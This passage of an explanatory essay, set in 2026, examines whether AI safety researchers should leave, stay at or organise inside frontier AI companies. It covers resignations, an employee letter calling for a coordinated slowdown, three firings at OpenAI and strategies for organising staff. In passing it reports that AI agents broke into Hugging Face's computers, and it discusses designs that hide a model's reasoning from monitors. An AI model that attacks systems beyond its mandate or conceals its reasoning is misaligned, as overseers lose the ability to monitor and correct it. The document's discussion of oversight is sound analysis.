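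Karpf, too, wants to slow the industry. He would do it by fighting data centres, because he trusts neither the companies nor the Trump administration to write the rules.

### Whether the alarm hides present harms

Natasha Lennard, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), doesn't think it matters much whether anyone is sincere. She mainly criticises the chief executives who called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. Talk of extinction came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms, and she finds it a convenient way for companies to avoid answering for harm they already do. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, similarly fears in *Prospect* that laws written for an imagined future will leave power with those who hold it today.

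If Lichtenberg is right about data centres, anger over present harms helped Coxon's warning to spread, so the two concerns weren't competing for attention, even though legislators have limited time. In Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments, reading about existential risk didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, which also suggests that the two don't compete. Bernie Sanders attacks the industry on both grounds. Lennard's charge fits executives better than Coxon, who had no company to protect. If executives do use his warning to change the subject, that is a reason to keep asking them about data centres, but it isn't evidence about superintelligence.

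### David Robinson and safety culture

On 3 October *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. According to thezvi, who quotes much of the essay, Robinson isn't very worried about extinction.

Coxon objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures are getting bigger as models improve. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of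 keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

This reverses the usual complaint about distance. Robinson knew well how companies build AI, and he complained that the builders don't know how other industries handle dangerous machines. Bender had asked for other kinds of expertise, and Robinson, an insider, asked for them too.

Several of the objections to Coxon don't apply to Robinson. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called Robinson's criticism substantive and said that Robinson hadn't arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk. Karpf would therefore have trouble calling him a Rationalist. A researcher who knows Robinson thought people should take notice when someone so pragmatic decides that a problem is too deep to fix from inside (Matias, 2026). Robinson's claims are also easier to check than Coxon's, because OpenAI could say how many aviation or nuclear safety engineers it employs.

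OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It had cancelled the release of a new model only days before, which supports its reply. But it cancelled the release after training and testing the model, and Robinson had complained that the company relies too much on catching problems late.

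An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale up much further, people learned that by releasing models gradually. This is a fair defence of past releases, but it is weaker now that learning this way can involve a model breaking into another company's computers.

Robinson's comparison with airports also has limits. Aviation engineers know a lot about how aircraft fail, but Robinson says nobody yet has the science to ensure that more capable models behave well unobserved. thezvi thinks the culture Robinson wants would have been right six months earlier and won't be enough for superintelligence. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, but said the decision to speak was his own. A sceptic could use that against him, but it doesn't affect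 whether OpenAI has any reactor engineers.

### What a person loses by leaving

People who resign lose their access immediately, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Coxon worked at Anthropic for four months. When the company delayed pretraining its next model in November, he could neither argue for the delay nor see how Anthropic decided on it, though pretraining used to be his job. OpenAI will keep publishing safety reports, but without the person who oversaw 12 of them.

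People who resign also lose their say in the company's decisions. Most employees have no formal vote on a release, but they can object in a meeting, refuse a task or advise a manager. After the alarm at OpenAI in June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Someone as worried as Coxon might have advised stopping it if he had been on duty, though the others might not have listened.

Some people give up less by leaving than this suggests. If Kokotajlo was right about the chilling effect, he knew things at OpenAI that he couldn't easily publish. A year after he left, he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, which the vice-president of the United States read. An internal memo probably wouldn't have reached him.

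Hirschman expected that when the most dissatisfied people left, the voice of those who remained would weaken. That can still happen at Anthropic, which now has one fewer worried researcher working on pretraining. In the short run, though, Coxon's exit strengthened the voice of his remaining colleagues by giving them an audience they had never had. He had ended his thread by asking researchers at the companies whether they would put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

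## Staff who stay and object

Many of the colleagues Coxon addressed have kept their jobs. People who worry about catastrophic risk have argued for years about whether anyone who shares that worry should stay at a frontier AI company, or join one at all.

### Taking the job

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, answers "it's complicated" in its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Some jobs, such as alignment research, protecting models from theft and writing safety policies, could reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. People who do this work inside a company have better models, more computing power and more information than people outside. But most jobs, from sales to making models more capable, mainly bring powerful AI closer and leave less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they strongly trust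 the company's leaders.

Some people excuse a harmful job by saying somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next applicant. The same reasoning favours taking a job that actually makes AI safer. So whether to take a job depends mostly on what that job does, which can be hard to tell and can change.

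When 80,000 Hours last updated the review substantially, in August 2024, it thought that building larger models sped up progress most and that later work such as fine-tuning did so less. Companies now do much more of their training in those later stages, which include reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models after the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who followed the 2024 advice could have taken a job in reinforcement learning thinking it was one of the less worrying ones.

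80,000 Hours also discloses a financial connection. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In an interview with Wiblin, he argued that only a competitive frontier company can take certain steps to reduce risk. The introduction to the interview acknowledges that his stake prevents people from seeing him as independent wherever he works. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the review criticises OpenAI at length and tells readers to distrust what companies say about themselves.

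The review draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours regards as experts. In one, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable. *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 replies. One expert thought the skills a junior employee gained would usually outweigh the danger she added. Another thought there was no plan to stop AI from destroying the world, and that nobody should contribute by publishing advances or getting investors excited. The 11 replies come from a hand-picked group, so they show that informed people disagree but not how many hold each view.

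### Whether the job changes the person

Several of those experts warned that working at an AI company can change a person's views. One had noticed that people at AI companies tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that motivated reasoning and conformity explained much of this. Another wouldn't be surprised if someone joined a company to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risk was overblown without hearing an argument that would have persuaded her at the start.

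Holly Elmore, a campaigner, makes the point far more harshly in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). In 2016 she thought safety-minded people should join OpenAI because it was small enough for them to affect its culture. She changed her mind after ChatGPT made the company's product extremely valuable. She now thinks one recruit has no real chance of changing a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". A reader replied that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

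It is hard to tell how common such corruption is. If people at AI companies are more relaxed about alignment, that could be because relaxed people are more willing to work there. Anthropic also doesn't fit the pattern well if Samuel Marks is right that its more senior employees are generally more worried. But Shaya Zarkesh said he didn't see how the company had affected his reasoning until he left, so an employee's confidence that she hasn't changed is weak evidence.

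Elmore thinks the greater harm is that people who work for the companies, hope to work for them or have friends there may avoid criticising them. One of her critics answered that a job at a company can also give a person the knowledge and standing to be heard. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, for example, kept former staff quiet, but Coxon would probably have had a much smaller audience if he had never worked at Anthropic.

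### Respectability and replacement

Opponents also object that safety staff improve a company's reputation. The writer Remmelt argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that looking serious about safety, which he calls "safety-washing", helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell products. He wanted 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at these companies, arguing that a community withdrawing its approval would send a message that one person's refusal can't. 80,000 Hours disagreed, saying it thought some of these jobs were the best step for some of its readers.

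A commenter on Remmelt's post gave the usual reply, that if careful people stay away, less careful people will take their jobs. The commenter argued that safety-washing would continue, slightly less competently, and fewer people inside would argue that the technology could kill everyone. This would gradually make the whole company less cautious, the commenter thought, since colleagues' beliefs tend to converge. Elmore, when asked, said that almost nothing would change if safety-minded staff left all at once, because they weren't influencing the companies anyway.

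Both predictions are guesses, but OpenAI's experience partly tests them. By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Two years later, OpenAI staff failed to stop a test run after an alarm. The departures may have contributed, but the company also grew and changed in many other ways. Its remaining safety staff also included people who pressed hard for outside investigation.

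Some people stay mainly to raise the alarm if they see something terrible. Opponents give three reasons this could fail. Companies fear leaks, so they are likely to show the most important information only to senior staff. An employee who blows the whistle will probably lose access to sensitive work, so she has only one chance and may wait too long to use it. There may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders.

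The events of summer 2026 support the third reason better than the first. Fairly ordinary staff at OpenAI saw the agents' message board in May, but nobody understood it as an emergency. Coxon later caused great public alarm without revealing any secrets. Someone who plans to wait for conclusive proof may therefore not need it, and may not recognise it if she sees it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

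On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324.

The letter warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a joint slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

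In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Few well-known people from xAI signed.

The letter was aimed at Washington and had the companies' approval. A chief executive was among the signatories, so it was hardly a protest against employers. Most signatories risked little, and less than the employees who had supported SB 1047 against OpenAI's wishes in 2024. Still, the letter made it harder to claim that only outsiders or disgruntled former staff feared the pace of development.

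It is less clear how many employees agreed. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the signatures on the first day with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support, because the organisers seem to have focused on prominent researchers and many other employees may not have seen the letter in time. Still, the great majority of staff did not sign.

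Nate Soares thought the letter played down the danger. It opened by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by talking about how it improved commutes. He also thought "security measures" and "oversight" would do little against a superintelligence. thezvi agreed that the opening was weak but defended the vagueness, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures and probably no company's endorsement. Fortune (2026) suggests that the wording also reflected the companies' relations with a government that had recently restricted some of their models.

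Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories wanted government help. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. The dilemma fits a long slowdown better than a short one, since OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training later in the year without waiting for an agreement.

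### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two months after the letter, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Wang had signed the letter. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It begins with chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Investigators had relied on it to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that companies should preserve the ability to see a model's reasoning.

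In the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer without writing as much down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

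On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete themselves. About a week later, during the week of 28 September, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings at 2pm.

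The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October. They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and let its researchers talk openly with outside ones. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with these recommendations, but that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It said it had not fired them for raising concerns and never fired anyone for that (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement).

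The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem.

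All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI's shifting and unwritten reasons for the firings make the researchers' account more plausible, and so does the timing, since they had been arguing with the company about the subject of the leak. But a company that has lost a valuable secret has reason to investigate people who discuss it with outsiders, and OpenAI may have evidence it doesn't want to publish. Neither side can use the deleted messages to prove its case. Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for work, though this wasn't its only reason for firing the researchers.

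The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its relationship with METR, but in November it announced new work with METR and three other organisations. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking, which is harder to check. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise concerns. Staff could have this fear even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because those who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors, which OpenAI could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.

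### Organising

A single employee who objects is easy to dismiss or ignore, so some staff have begun to organise. Scott Alexander makes the case for organising on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and reports that a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more.

The group wouldn't have to become an officially recognised union, which needs majority support from workers in a secret ballot. As Alexander explains American labour law, two or more employees who act together over their working conditions are engaged in "concerted activity". A company may not fire people for belonging to such a group, talking to its members, planning demands with them or striking over working conditions. However, it can hire replacements during a strike and then decline to take the strikers back.

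The protection doesn't cover every safety concern. Staff could claim it if they went on strike over whistleblower rules or the size of a safety team, because these affect their work. Alexander thinks they could also claim it for a strike over AI that improves itself, because such AI would replace AI researchers. But he doubts they could claim it for a strike over the risk that AI might destroy the world, since the law would count this as a working condition only if it harmed their workplace more than everything else. They could still strike, but the company could fire them for it.

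Alexander doesn't think this matters much, because leading researchers are extremely valuable and a company would be reluctant to lose dozens at once. That is probably true of the people who train the models, but less obviously true of safety staff, who have the strongest reason to strike. OpenAI fired three well-known safety staff on the same day and accepted the bad publicity. An effective strike would therefore need many of the people who train the models, including some who aren't especially worried about catastrophe.

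His most ambitious idea addresses the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose OpenAI's managers order a design that hides more of a model's reasoning, arguing that Anthropic will build it if OpenAI doesn't. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask organised staff at Anthropic whether they would also refuse to build it. If both groups refused, neither company would have to fear falling behind the other. Companies could break competition law by making such a deal themselves, but agreements between workers face less scrutiny.

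Alexander concedes that this example may be borderline legal, particularly if it looked like a secret deal between the two chief executives. Official unions have more protection from competition law but less freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could build the design anyway. He also thinks the opportunity may be short, because AI could start to replace these researchers as early as 2027.

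He adds that a union might have made OpenAI more careful about firing the three researchers. But the law he describes may not have protected them, because OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling information, not for acting together. He also says the accusations against them now seem false, which is a stronger claim than the public evidence supports.

### Whether pressure works

Wiblin thinks pressure from staff and the public has a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort people have put into it. He gives two reasons. Many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and managers fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. He doesn't set out a full record, but some of the main cases are public:

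| Pressure | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI staff demand Altman's return, 2023 | Altman returned and the board changed |
| Former staff and journalists attack OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, 2024 | OpenAI dropped them |
| OpenAI's safety staff ask for more computing power, 2024 | The team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it |
| Employees of several companies support SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI stayed opposed and Newsom vetoed the bill |
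| Critics attack Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it |
| OpenAI researchers press for outside oversight, 2026 | OpenAI fired three of them, then announced four outside partners |

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* adds that OpenAI made "meaningful clarifications and commitments" after staff raised concerns about its political activities, but it doesn't say what these were.

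The clearest success for staff was Altman's return to OpenAI, which had nothing to do with making AI safer. After the board dismissed him in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign. Their threat to leave was credible because Altman seemed ready to take them to Microsoft. Several of the company's most prominent safety staff apparently didn't sign. The episode shows that employees can overrule a board when nearly all of them agree and have somewhere else to go. By contrast, only 3.3% of OpenAI's staff signed the pacing letter on its first day, and they weren't threatening to leave.

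Pressure from staff has worked best on things that embarrassed a company and were easy to change, such as a contract clause or the wording of a draft. It has worked less well when staff wanted money, computing power or a slower release. OpenAI had promised its superintelligence safety team 20% of its computing power, but Jan Leike said the team was "struggling for compute". The Next Web (2026) reports that the company also lost or closed two later teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. OpenAI argues for putting safety work inside its research teams, so closing a separate team doesn't necessarily mean it does less safety work.

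Wiblin's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though the record has gaps. A manager who drops a bad idea because she expects staff to object leaves no public trace, and neither do most complaints that managers ignore. The training delays of late 2026 could be the most important success, but accidents, public alarm and the companies' own judgement were also reasons to delay.

### Conditions for staying

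People who accept some of the opponents' arguments and still take the job have suggested ways to protect their judgement. 80,000 Hours advises them to keep enough money to leave, keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, and notice if managers gradually move them from safety work to something else. A reader of Elmore's post suggested living well below the salary and announcing in advance yellow lines that would make the employee seriously reconsider and red lines that would make her resign. Carlsmith did something similar when he published his doubts about Anthropic before joining.

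Staff who set red lines for resigning need to word them carefully. Suppose an Anthropic employee had promised to resign if the company broke its Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it changed the policy rather than breaking it, so her promise would not have required her to resign. She would have done better to name a specific event, such as the company training a more dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and to ask a friend outside the company to judge whether it had happened.

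That friend needs to be able to judge from public information. The three OpenAI researchers had the kind of outside contacts that 80,000 Hours recommends, and they say they lost their jobs because of them. An employee who wants to discuss her work with an outside researcher should get written permission covering what she may share and how. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, but that didn't prevent the dispute about the channel they used.

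Potential whistleblowers should talk to a lawyer before they complain to a manager. Alexander's contacts recommend Psst, a non-profit that gives legal advice to worried technology workers. They warn that companies easily connect an anonymous disclosure with the person who raised the same complaint internally a month earlier, and that some companies check who has opened a leaked document unusually often. A lawyer can also help someone who plans to resign, because a valuable employee may be able to win a change by threatening to leave.

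Employees who stay quiet to protect a future disclosure give up the chance to change a decision now, which is a problem if everyone does it. 80,000 Hours advises employees to raise concerns but choose their battles, and it thinks criticism carries more weight when it comes from someone who is very good at their job.
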